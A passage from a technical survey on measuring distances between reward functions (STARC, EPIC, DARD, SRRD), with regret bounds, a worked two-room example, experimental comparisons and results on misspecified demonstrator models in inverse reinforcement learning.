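The proof of soundness applies this argument to the standardised rewards, where the STARC distance limits $\delta$. Multiplying by the size of the canonical reward, $n(c(R_1))$, then returns the standardised values to their original scale, but the bound is stated in terms of the range of $J_1$. Both quantities are norms on the space of canonical rewards. On a finite-dimensional space, any two norms are within constant factors of each other, so the proof can replace $n(c(R_1))$ with the range of $J_1$ by using a larger $U$.

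In the two-room example, the first part of the argument contributes a factor of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the policy is "always stay" and the norm is $L_2$, the canonical reward's length is at most 1.76 times the range, so the proof gives $U\approx 35$. The reward with an extra 0.5 for staying in A is at distance 0.13, so the bound allows a loss of about 450% of the range. This is uninformative, because no loss can exceed 100% of the range.

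### Why a large distance implies a possible loss

The proof of completeness is geometric, and the two-room example is small enough to draw. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it tries to leave A and how often it tries to leave B, with later attempts discounted. "Always stay" is at (0, 0), the sensible policy is at (1.22, 0), and "always move" is at (5.32, 4.68). All other policies lie in the triangle with these corners. In a larger environment, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat faces, in $|\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1)$ dimensions.

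As in the proof of the policy-ordering theorem, policies with equal value under a reward lie on parallel lines. If two rewards rank policies differently, their lines cross at an angle. Moving along a line for the learned reward $R_2$ leaves the value under $R_2$ unchanged, while the true value falls in proportion to the distance moved and the sine of the angle.

To turn this into a bound, Skalse and colleagues show that the angle between two standardised rewards is at least a constant times their STARC distance. These rewards may not lie entirely within the directions the polytope spans, so the proof projects them onto those directions. The projection can reduce an angle only by a limited factor, because it maps different canonical rewards to different points. The polytope also contains a small ball. Whatever the direction of the lines, two policies on opposite sides of this ball have the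 same learned value but different true values, and the difference grows with the angle.

The reward with the extra 0.5 shows that such a switch can cause a large loss. Suppose an agent always tries to leave A and tries to leave B 29% of the time. It earns 5.0 under both rewards. An agent that always stays in A also earns 5 under the learned reward, but it earns nothing under the true one. Replacing the first agent with the second therefore loses 57% of the attainable range under the true reward, even though both rewards have the same optimal policy.

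The angle here is only 7.3 degrees, but the loss of true value is large because the triangle is 7.1 long and only 0.80 wide, and the true value changes only across its width. With a slight tilt, the agent can move a long way along the triangle and lose much of the true value.

### Any two such distances agree up to constants

Suppose $d_a$ and $d_b$ are both sound and complete, with constants $U_a, L_a$ and $U_b, L_b$. Completeness of the first and soundness of the second give

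$$L_a\,d_a(R_1,R_2)\;\le\;W\;\le\;U_b\,d_b(R_1,R_2),$$

so $d_a\le (U_b/L_a)\,d_b$. Exchanging the two distances gives the opposite bound. If $R_1$ is trivial and $R_2$ is not, the argument works with the rewards swapped, because distances are symmetric. If both are trivial, both distances are 0.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve significantly on STARC. This is right about which pairs of rewards are at distance 0 and which sequences of learned rewards approach the true one, but it leaves open which of two imperfect rewards is better. The habit reward is closer to the true reward than the reward with the extra 0.5 when the canonicalisation uses "always stay", but further away with the minimal canonicalisation.

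### How EPIC and DARD fail

EPIC has an upper bound on regret, which Skalse and colleagues extend from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. But the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward, not its range, and redistribution can make a reward arbitrarily large without changing any policy's value.

Their counterexample starts with a reward and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders, and adds the same large redistribution to both. In the two rooms, we can add 5 for getting through the door from A and −20 for finding it stuck. The best policy under one reward is still among the worst under the other. But the shared numbers dominate both rewards, so their EPIC distance with uniform coverage is only 0.05. Making the redistribution ten times larger reduces the distance to about 0.005, but the worst-case regret remains 100%, so no constant $U$ is large enough.

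This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved. For the pair at distance 0.05, their bound on the loss is about 478, but no policy in this building can lose more than 8.78. The same construction works in any environment, and against every distance that standardises rewards as STARC does but removes only shaping.

EPIC isn't complete either. The two earlier rewards that swap 1 and 0.5 between the outcomes of choosing *stay* in B have an EPIC distance of 0.36, even though they rank policies identically in every building. Skalse and colleagues use a pair like this to show that, under almost any definition of regret, EPIC can't bound it from below.

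The counterexample for DARD has three states in a cycle, where every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions both give 0 on every possible transition. On impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. No agent can collect these rewards, so all policies are equally good under both functions. But DARD evaluates some impossible transitions, and with uniform coverage and $\gamma=0.9$ the DARD distance between the two functions is 0.998, almost the maximum.

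Leaving impossible transitions out of the coverage distribution doesn't solve the problem in general. In this example, both canonical rewards would then be zero and their correlation undefined. The earlier reward with a million for an impossible move from A to B had a DARD distance of 0.93 even when the coverage contained only possible transitions. Whether DARD is sound remains open, since nobody has proved a regret bound for it.

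### A guarantee for one environment

EPIC's small distance between two opposite rewards seems more reasonable if the building might change. If the door opens only half the time, trying it from A loses 7.5 on average under either reward, because both rewards include the same redistribution. The optimal agent for each reward therefore stays in A forever. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for this kind of uncertainty.

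They also note that a distance that ignores the transition probabilities can't bound regret from below in every environment, because all policies may earn the same reward when every action leads to a random state. STARC avoids this problem because its definition includes the transition probabilities. With random transitions like these, any two rewards that depend only on the state are trivial, so the STARC distance between them is 0.

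The guarantee may not hold if the environment changes. When the door has an 80% chance of opening, the redistributed reward is at distance 0 from the true reward and its worst-case regret is zero. At 75%, the distance is 0.10 and the worst-case regret is 48%. At 50%, the distance is 1.12 and the optimal policy for the redistributed reward earns nothing under the true reward. The guarantee is even more fragile with larger numbers. If the reward were 500 for getting through the door and −2,000 for finding it stuck, a drop from 80% to 79% would lower the average reward per attempt by 25.

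Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on dynamics a meaningful limitation, because one can compute the distance with samples from the environment where the reward will be used. This works if that environment is known. With a short list of candidate environments, one could compute the distance in each and rely on the largest. Without such a list, EPIC's weaker guarantee may be the only one available.

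### How small is small enough?

The constants in the general proofs only have to exist, so nobody tried to make them small. In the two rooms, we can find the best possible $U$ directly. Let $u$ and $v$ be the standardised true and learned rewards, each a pair of numbers with length 1, and let $z$ be the difference in visit counts between the old policy and the new one. The learned reward ranks the new policy at least as high when $v\cdot z\le 0$. The standardised loss is then

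$$u\cdot z\;\le\;(u-v)\cdot z\;\le\;d(R_1,R_2)\cdot|z|.$$

No two points in the triangle are more than 7.1 apart, and the range of a standardised reward is at least 0.80, the triangle's smallest width. The worst-case regret is therefore at most 7.1/0.80 ≈ 8.8 times the distance. For rewards very close to the true one, the ratio of worst-case regret to distance can come arbitrarily near this limit, so no smaller constant works. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% of the range, the distance must be below about 0.011.

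With the minimal canonicalisation, the best constant falls to about 1.6. This canonicalisation measures visit counts for each transition separately, which gives a triangle much closer to equilateral, with sides of 13.3, 11.6 and 10.2. Joar Skalse's doctoral thesis (2025) explains part of the difference with a general result. One of the constants depends on how tilted the canonicalisation is, and its smallest value is 1, for an orthogonal projection.

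| Learned reward | Distance, always stay | Distance, minimal | Worst-case regret | Regret of its optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributed | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| True plus 0.05 for staying in A | 0.007 | 0.05 | 6% | 0% |
| Habit reward | 0.06 | 0.65 | 53% | 0% |
| True plus 0.5 for staying in A | 0.13 | 0.50 | 57% | 0% |
| 1 for staying in either room | 1.37 | 0.88 | 100% | 100% |

Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 on their scale from 0 to 1 as very large, with the two rewards "nearly orthogonal". The reward with the extra 0.5 is at a distance of only 0.25, but it allows a loss of more than half the range. We therefore can't call a distance small without knowing its own constant.

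The lower bound can be weak too. With "always stay", the best $L$ in the two rooms is about 0.11. A distance of 0.13 alone therefore implies only that the worst-case regret is between 1.4% and 100%.

Both constants depend on the environment. If the door opened once in a thousand attempts, the best $U$ for the "always stay" distance would be about 112 instead of 8.8. A reward that depends only on what the agent does in B would then have a tiny range, because the agent would rarely be there. A small error in the rewards for A could easily outweigh it.

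In an environment small enough to list, one can compute the worst-case regret for two given rewards without the constants, by solving a linear programme, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are the visit counts of the two policies. This gives the exact percentages in the table, and a computer can solve much larger cases. The constants matter when the environment is too large to solve this way, or when someone wants to prove a result about every reward an algorithm might learn.

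### Infinitely many states or actions

The proofs also require finite sets of states and actions. A single state with a million actions shows what can go wrong as the number of actions grows. Suppose half the actions have a true reward of 1 and the other half 0, and a learned reward is correct for all of them except one, to which it gives 2 instead of 0. An agent that optimises the learned reward will always choose that action, so it gets the lowest possible true return instead of the highest.

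The minimal canonicalisation subtracts the average reward here. The resulting $L_2$ distance is only about 0.004, because one wrong entry hardly affects the length of a vector with a million entries, so the constant $U$ must be at least 250. This minimum grows with the square root of the number of actions, so with infinitely many actions there may be no large enough constant.

With the same canonicalisation and the $L_\infty$ norm in both steps, the two rewards are at the maximum distance of 2. But this norm depends on the single largest entry, which a random sample of actions will almost certainly miss. Skalse and colleagues leave extending the theory to continuous environments for future work. EPIC's bound for such environments doesn't cover an isolated error like this one, because it assumes that similar transitions have similar rewards.

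### Is the worst case too strict?

The habit reward and the reward with the extra 0.5 would both be harmless to an agent that optimises them perfectly in the original building. Their worst-case regret is high because the definition of regret covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no training process would produce. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

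Skalse's thesis calls two rewards *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. It proves that unhackable rewards rank all policies identically unless at least one of them is trivial, so this condition doesn't usefully weaken the requirement of identical rankings. We can see why in the triangle. If the lines of equal value for two rewards cross inside it, some policies near the crossing lie above one line and below the other, and moving from the crossing to one of them raises one value and lowers the other.

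A more tolerant criterion therefore has to accept some loss or leave some policies out. In the two rooms, both rewards would pass if the criterion left out policies that choose at random. The deterministic policies produce only three kinds of behaviour from A: staying forever, always moving, and moving to B and staying there. Neither reward ranks a worse one of these above a better one. The 57% loss occurs only if the agent leaves B some of the time. But real agents often behave randomly while they learn, and someone who uses the learned reward to choose between two half-trained agents could incur a loss of this kind.

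### Low training error is a weaker guarantee

Developers usually know a learned reward's average error on data but not its distance from the true reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a given data distribution that covers every transition, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any error level fixed in advance, however low, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward with that error still leads to high regret.

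The two-room example shows both halves of the result. Suppose the agent stays in A in one of every thousand recorded steps, and a learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 for staying in A. Its average absolute error over the recorded steps is only 0.001. But an agent that optimises this reward stays in A forever, because staying earns 10 under the learned reward while going to B earns 8.78, and so it loses the whole range of true return. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is 1.37, which clearly shows the problem.

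With the same data, an average error below about 0.00088 would rule out this failure, because the mistaken reward for staying in A would then be too small to change the optimal policy. But if only one step in a million in the data showed an agent staying in A, the average error could be as low as 0.000001 and the trained agent would still stay there. Fluri and colleagues show that the same difficulty remains when training penalises the agent for moving far from a reference policy. Developers commonly use such a penalty when they train language models on human feedback.

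In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study rewards learned from preferences. They warn that checking the policy trained together with a reward may also not reveal that the reward fails to train a new policy from scratch. The adversarial rewards in PointMaze failed in this way.

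## How well do these distances predict behaviour in experiments?

In small random environments, where researchers can compute everything exactly, STARC distances predict regret better than EPIC and DARD. The evidence from larger problems is weaker. On a simulated robot arm, a STARC distance estimated from samples was 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. When language models wrote rewards for simulated robots, each reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward hardly predicted how well the trained robots performed.

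### Thousands of random rewards

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures in 192 random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. Each action could lead to about five states. In each environment, they generated 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are usually almost unrelated, so the researchers moved from one to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons, ranging from nearly identical rewards to almost unrelated ones.

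For each comparison, they found the best policy under each reward and measured how much it lost under the other, as a share of the attainable range. They then averaged the two losses. This average is less strict than the worst-case regret in the STARC theorems, which covers every pair of policies. For example, the habit reward would have zero regret by this measure because it has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

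The table gives the correlation between distance and regret. The first four columns use the same norm to normalise and to measure distance. The weighted norm multiplies each entry by the probability of its transition, so impossible transitions contribute zero. The last column uses no normalisation and measures distance with $L_2$.

| Canonicalisation | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_\infty$ | Weighted $L_1$ | Not normalised |
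|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.598 | 0.304 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.554 | 0.830 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.552 | 0.835 | 0.125 |
| Value function only | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.123 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.756 | 0.873 | 0.146 |

Normalisation matters most. Without it, no correlation in the table exceeds 0.31, probably because the random rewards varied widely in scale but regret doesn't depend on scale.

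The choice of norm also affects the correlation. The $L_2$ norm squares each entry, so large differences dominate, and $L_\infty$ depends only on the largest. In these environments, the best policy depends on rewards in many states, so $L_\infty$ discards useful information. Switching from $L_2$ to weighted $L_1$ raises EPIC's correlation from 0.778 to 0.830, closing more than half the gap to VAL's 0.856. Weighting makes no difference to VAL with $L_1$, because VAL assigns the same value to every next state of an action and the weights for those states sum to 1.

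A distance can predict behaviour much less well if it uses different norms for normalising and measuring. EPIC's correlation falls to 0.224 when it normalises with the weighted $L_2$ norm but measures with the ordinary one. The weighted norm ignores impossible transitions, which the ordinary norm counts in full.

The "value function only" row shows how much removing S'-redistribution helps, because this method subtracts a value function as VAL does but doesn't average over next states. With weighted $L_1$, its correlation is 0.867, almost as high as VAL's. A version that normalises with ordinary $L_1$ and measures with weighted $L_1$ reaches 0.876, the highest of all. In this test, giving little weight to unlikely transitions worked about as well as removing redistribution. But VAL depends less on the choice of norm, and it beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations.

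The test also favoured VAL. Each random reward gave a separate number to all 32 possible next states of every action, although the action could reach only about five of them. EPIC's averages include the numbers for the unreachable states. Rewards that people write usually depend much less on the next state, so the gap could be smaller for those rewards. Skalse and colleagues call their results on which STARC distance works best indicative but not conclusive.

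### Why a distance of zero came out as 0.90

Skalse and colleagues then estimated distances on Reacher, the simulated robot arm, from samples and learned value functions, using VAL with $L_2$ for both steps. These are the estimated distances from the true reward:

| Reward | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | Not computed | 1.26 |
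| Random | About 1.41 if unrelated | 1.38 |
| True reward times −1 | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the expected order, but their values are badly off. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too large because the distance adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel. That explains the estimate for the shaped copy but not the one in the last row, which is too small.

Errors pull every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Two unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ between them are $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ apart, so the estimates for the shaped copy and the negative correspond to cosines of 0.60 and −0.46, when the true cosines are 1 and −1. Independent errors in two canonical rewards lengthen both vectors without making them more alike or more opposed, so the cosine moves towards zero after normalisation.

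The value networks are a likely source of these errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state's value can be about 100 times the reward for a single step, and VAL subtracts one such value from another. A 1% error in the values can therefore change the result by as much as the reward itself, unless the errors in neighbouring states cancel.

These estimates can still rank very different rewards, but they aren't reliable enough to use in a regret bound or compare with a fixed threshold. For example, the reward with the second target is mostly the true reward, yet its estimate of 1.26 is close to that of a random reward.

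### When the data cover few transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues developed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD, 2025) for cases where rewards are known for only some transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that can only step to neighbouring squares makes fewer than 400 different transitions, however much data is collected.

EPIC's average for a state needs the reward for moving from it to each other state. Its usual sampling formula sums the rewards in the data but divides by the number that full coverage would provide, so each missing reward counts as zero. Those zeros don't change when someone shapes the reward, so the potentials no longer cancel.

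In the two rooms, only the two transitions in which *stay* changes the room are impossible. If their rewards are missing and counted as zero, the EPIC distance between the true reward and the shaped one, measured over the six possible transitions, rises from 0 to 0.48. Averaging over only the recorded rewards still gives a distance of 0.38, because the averages for A and B then cover different mixtures of next rooms.

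Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the problem in an example with eight states and a reward of 1 everywhere, which they shape with random potentials. With full coverage, the canonical reward for a given transition is the same whatever the potential, as it should be. Its standard deviation across potentials rises to 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and to 7.36 when 77% are missing.

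SRRD relies mainly on next states that occur in the data. Let $r(X,Y)$ be the average reward for going from a state in $X$ to a state in $Y$ by a random action. The canonical form is then

$$\begin{aligned}C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') &+ \gamma\big[r(s',S_1)+\gamma\, r(S_1,S_5)\big] - \big[r(s,S_2)+\gamma\, r(S_2,S_6)\big]\\ &- \gamma\big[r(S_3,S_4)+\gamma\, r(S_4,S_5)-r(S_3,S_6)\big].\end{aligned}$$

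Here $S_1$ contains states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ contains non-terminal states that follow $s$. $S_3$ contains the starting states of all transitions in the data, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow them. $S_5$ contains the states that follow those in $S_1$, and $S_6$ contains the states that follow those in $S_2$.

The first bracket is the average discounted reward for two steps from $s'$, and the second is the same average from $s$. Under potential shaping, the first bracket cancels the potential of $s'$ in the transition's own reward, and the second cancels the potential of $s$. This leaves only potentials for $S_5$ and $S_6$, which the third bracket cancels. Only the terms $r(S_3,S_6)$ and $r(S_4,S_5)$ pair states that may never follow one another in the data. The data will usually contain some of those pairs, because $S_1$ is part of $S_4$ and $S_2$ is part of $S_3$.

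SRRD is sensitive to redistribution because its corrections depend on $s$ and $s'$ but not on the action. The −20 for finding the door stuck and the 0 for staying in A therefore get the same correction and remain 20 apart.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also bound how much shaping can remain when transitions are missing. If $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most $M/3Z$ for SRRD, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/Z$ for EPIC. The proof assumes that almost all the missing transitions are between states that don't follow one another. The error measure divides by the number of terms in the canonical form, which favours SRRD because SRRD has eight terms and the others have four.

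Experiments on a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls compared a reward with its shaped copy, each recorded in separate runs of a random policy, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with less data than EPIC or DARD. When agents could move only to adjacent squares, the data covered less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than a Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

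Their second experiment used the distances to identify agents, with a classifier that assigned each reward to the agent whose known rewards were closest. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with hand-specified rewards and rewards from three IRL algorithms. Averaged over the 28 combinations of domain and reward source, accuracy was 67.3% without canonicalisation, 69.9% with EPIC, 70.0% with DARD and 73.6% with SRRD. SRRD was the most accurate in 23 of the combinations. This is good evidence that SRRD groups rewards from the same agent, but it doesn't show that SRRD predicts how much an agent would lose by optimising the wrong reward.

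These comparisons leave out STARC because of the computation needed for value functions, so they don't show whether VAL would have done better or worse on the same data. SRRD also needs a lot of computation. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, EPIC takes on the order of a million operations and SRRD a billion.

### Good robots, distant rewards

In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested EPIC on rewards that language models wrote as code. In each round, a model proposes rewards, a learning algorithm trains policies on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. The model does not see the benchmark's own reward, called the reference reward.

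For four such methods, the study measured the EPIC distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each round. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance was about 0.2 for three methods and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four other simulated control tasks, it was between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The written rewards were clearly related to the reference reward, but revision generally didn't bring them closer to it. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10.

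Distance also barely predicted performance. The Spearman rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others. On some individual tasks it was as strong as −0.4 or +0.4.

The gap between this result and the 0.778 that EPIC achieved in random environments may come from the rewards tested, which were very different. The random test included everything from near-copies to unrelated rewards. This study measured only the best reward from each round, which excluded most of the failures. In one round, the eight proposed rewards trained policies with success rates from 0% to 89%, and the method kept only the best. The existing methods also score near the maximum on six of the ten arm tasks, which leaves little difference in performance to predict.

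A good reward can also differ from the reference reward. The arm tasks are scored by the share of attempts that succeed, while the reference reward gives partial credit for reaching, grasping and placing. A different reward can lead to the same success, just as the habit reward produces the best behaviour in the original two rooms despite an EPIC distance of 0.45. The reference reward may also fail to capture what people want. On a separate humanoid benchmark, a scripted robot that hopped facing backwards earned about as much reference reward for walking as some trained policies.

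These distances also ignore shaping and scale, both of which can affect how easy a reward is to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly found that, in language models, a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy in a fixed amount of time if it scores the policy's current answers about the same. Sometimes even the true reward trained a worse policy than an imperfect substitute. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that higher accuracy on familiar data doesn't necessarily make a reward model better for training policies.

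The study may have missed real errors because its 1,024 transitions came only from policies that could already do the task, while a new policy has to learn from the rewards for its early mistakes. Gleave and colleagues showed with their Mirage reward that errors away from an expert's path can ruin training without affecting the measured distance.

EPIC's method may be part of the problem. It canonicalises rewards by pairing random states, and the study used only 128 samples for this. If the code computes a robot's speed from its change in position, two random positions can imply an impossible speed, which distorts the averages.

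The limited range of rewards and the mismatch between the score and the reference reward could explain the result without any fault in EPIC. The study doesn't separate these causes. Measuring all eight candidates in each round, including the failures, would show whether EPIC distinguishes bad rewards from good ones. Repeating the measurement with transitions from throughout training would test the effect of coverage, and repeating it with VAL would test the effect of EPIC's canonicalisation.

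### Recent uses

EPIC remains the usual choice in applied work. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to evaluate vision-language models that score robots' behaviour from images. Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the true reward in every environment tested, and agents trained on the fine-tuned models learned faster. The habit reward and the redistributed reward have the same optimal policy as the true reward, but EPIC places both at a positive distance from it. The paper therefore overstates when it describes EPIC as capturing only differences that affect optimal behaviour.

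Some papers use the name "EPIC distance" for a simpler calculation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) scores predicted rewards by their "EPIC distance" from the true ones, but its formula is the Pearson distance between the two sets of rewards, without canonicalisation. With this formula, over the six possible transitions in the two rooms, the shaped reward is 0.67 from the true one, almost as far as an unrelated reward. The formula is reasonable if the goal is to predict one particular reward, but it doesn't ignore shaping.

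In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) use EPIC to train a reward model rather than to test one. They label each moment of a demonstration video with the number of the task step in progress, treat these step numbers as the true reward, and train the model to minimise the EPIC distance between its reward and the step numbers. The model's reward depends only on what the robot sees, so canonicalisation only subtracts the average reward, and the loss depends only on the correlation between the model's reward and the step numbers.

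A reward can match the labels while staying constant within each step, so a low distance wasn't enough to give robots useful guidance. Kim and colleagues therefore added a term that makes the reward rise as the demonstration progresses. They also trained agents on the reward, added the agents' unsuccessful attempts to the data and retrained the model, so that it learned from more than expert behaviour. With the complete system, real robots learned to assemble furniture.

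These distances have been applied less often to reward models for language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) standardises reward models so that those with the same policy ordering count as equal. It then compares the distribution of scores from a learned model with that from a "gold" model, which stands in for the true reward. It repeats this on 2,000 unseen instructions after every 300 training steps, so the comparison follows the policy as its answers change. Comparing distributions can miss errors, because two reward models can produce the same distribution while giving high scores to different answers.

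A STARC distance would compare the scores answer by answer, and its canonical form is simple if one treats the prompt as the starting state and the whole answer as a single action. Nothing follows the answer, so shaping can only add the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt. VAL removes that number by subtracting the average score of answers from a fixed model $\pi$:

$$c(R)(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi(x)}\big[R(x,y')\big],$$

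where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. This needs no value network, only several answers to each prompt. The result would still depend on which answers the researcher sampled, and training may lead the policy to very different ones.

### What to report with a distance

A distance of 0.2 means little unless readers know how the researchers computed it and what values to expect. A useful report would include:

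- The discount factor, the environment's transition probabilities or simulator, and whether the reward will be used in that same environment.
- The canonicalisation, including any policy it uses, the norms for both steps, and whether the scale runs to 1 or 2.
- The source and number of the transitions, both for canonicalising and for comparing, and how the method handles missing ones.
- The estimated distances from the true reward to a shaped copy, an unrelated reward and its own negative, using the same procedure and separately trained value networks. On Reacher, the shaped copy's 0.90 would warn readers not to take the other values literally.
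- The variation between repeated estimates.

Researchers should also say what they want the distance to predict. If they only need good decisions from a series of reward estimates, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) offers a more direct measure, the total true reward lost by taking the best action under each estimate. If they plan to train a new agent, the transitions should include some from agents trained on the learned reward, since those agents are the most likely to exploit its errors.

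## How wrong is the learned reward if the demonstrator is modelled wrongly?

Most results about ambiguity assume that the learner's model of the demonstrator is right. For a human demonstrator, the model is always somewhat wrong, because nobody is exactly Boltzmann-rational, and researchers can detect differences between recorded human behaviour and behaviour generated by the standard models. Some errors, such as misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is, do no harm, but others can ruin the result. In the two-room example, assuming a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.9 can produce a reward that makes an agent stay in A forever, though only if the learner allows very large rewards.

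### When a wrong model still gives the right answer

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate use two functions to describe the problem. The function $g$ maps the true reward $R^\star$ to the demonstrator's actual policy, and $f$ is the mapping that the learner assumes. The learner sees $g(R^\star)$ and chooses a reward $R'$ that satisfies $f(R') = g(R^\star)$. The assumed model is robust to the mistake if, for every possible true reward, every such $R'$ is equivalent to $R^\star$. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards order policies the same way, or only that they have the same optimal policies.

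The definition also requires that the two functions differ, that the assumed model can produce any policy the demonstrator might show, and that the learner gets an equivalent reward when its model is right.

If the last condition holds, the harmless mistakes are easy to describe. They are exactly the ones where

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some function $t$ that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must behave just as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward. The learner then recovers $t(R^\star)$ instead of $R^\star$, which makes no difference.

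A wrong temperature is a mistake of this kind, because it only changes the scale of the learned reward. This is true even if the temperature depends on the reward, as it would for someone who takes more care when more is at stake.

Here is what each of the three standard models tolerates:

| Assumed model | Policy ordering is right if the demonstrator... | Optimal policies are right if the demonstrator... |
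|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No guarantee, even with the right model | Fits the model exactly |
| Boltzmann-rational | Is Boltzmann-rational with any $\beta$ | Takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises causal entropy with any weight $\alpha$ | Acts like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies |

The optimality model tolerates no mistakes. A demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability reveals only the set of optimal policies, so any change in this behaviour either implies a different set of optimal policies or is consistent with no reward.

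The Boltzmann model tolerates more misspecification because it also uses the frequency of mistakes, which a learner doesn't need if it only has to find an optimal policy. For example, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers the wrong penalties from the earlier demonstrator with a fixed 5% error rate, but it still finds the optimal policy.

This guarantee doesn't cover the MCE demonstrator, because that demonstrator may prefer a suboptimal action. Suppose it must choose one of two doors and then press one of two buttons, which ends the task. Behind the first door, each button gives a reward of 1. Behind the second, one gives 1.2 and the other −10. The second door is better, but with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ an MCE demonstrator chooses the first 61% of the time, because it values being able to press either button without losing reward. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise would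 conclude that the first door is better.

Tolerance of a wrong temperature probably extends to other models of noisy behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model is continuous and multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the behaviour it produces, then it produces the same behaviour for every reward. This is because one can shrink any reward towards zero without changing the behaviour, so the behaviour must be the same as for a reward of zero. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the scale of the reward, and a learner that misjudges this response only gets the scale wrong.

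### Measuring the error with STARC

The definition above treats a tiny change in the policy ordering as seriously as a complete reversal. In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced equivalence with distance. An assumed model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ d(R_1,R_2)\le\epsilon,$$

along with similar technical conditions. They use the STARC distance with the minimal canonicalisation, on the scale from 0 to 1.

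The table below gives this distance for a learner in the two rooms. The learner assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, knows everything else, and sees the demonstrator's exact policy in each case.

| Real demonstrator | Distance between learned and true reward |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 2$ | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, but stays in A one percentage point more often | 0.02 |
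| Maximum causal entropy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.06 |
| Boltzmann-rational, $\beta = 1$ in A and $\beta = 2$ in B | 0.22 |
| Chooses the wrong action 5% of the time in both rooms | 0.32 |

The learned reward has the right optimal policy in every row, but the fourth row shows that a wrong temperature is harmless only if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the demonstrator takes more care in B, the learned reward overstates how bad it is to leave B.

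The MCE demonstrator fails the exact test for policy ordering, but the resulting error is fairly small here. With the best constant for these rooms, a distance of 0.06 limits worst-case regret to about 20% of the attainable range.

For the Boltzmann and MCE models, the rule for harmless mistakes has a close counterpart. The assumed model is $\epsilon$-robust exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the model would with a reward at most $\epsilon$ away from the true one. Skalse and Abate also work out how much the reward can change. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, which are free, the change must have length at most

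$$\lVert c(R)\rVert_2\,\sin(2\arcsin\epsilon),$$

where $c(R)$ is the canonical reward and $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. This follows from the geometry. A distance of $\epsilon$ on this scale corresponds to an angle of $2\arcsin\epsilon$, and the shortest change that turns a vector by that angle is its length times the sine of the angle. For small $\epsilon$, the limit is about $2\epsilon$ times the length of the canonical reward.

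For example, suppose a slightly lazy demonstrator acts as though staying in A gave a reward of 0.05. The canonical form of the true reward has length 0.89, so the distance is at most 0.028 by the formula, and the actual distance is 0.025.

### Small changes in behaviour

Ideally, if a demonstrator behaved almost as the model predicts, the learned reward would be almost right. Sampling errors would then be harmless too, because an estimated policy differs only slightly from the real one.

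Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for this. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is always within $\delta$ of what the model predicts. The learned reward is then guaranteed to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one if and only if the model satisfies

$$d(R_1,R_2) > \epsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ d_\Pi\big(f(R_1),f(R_2)\big) > \delta$$

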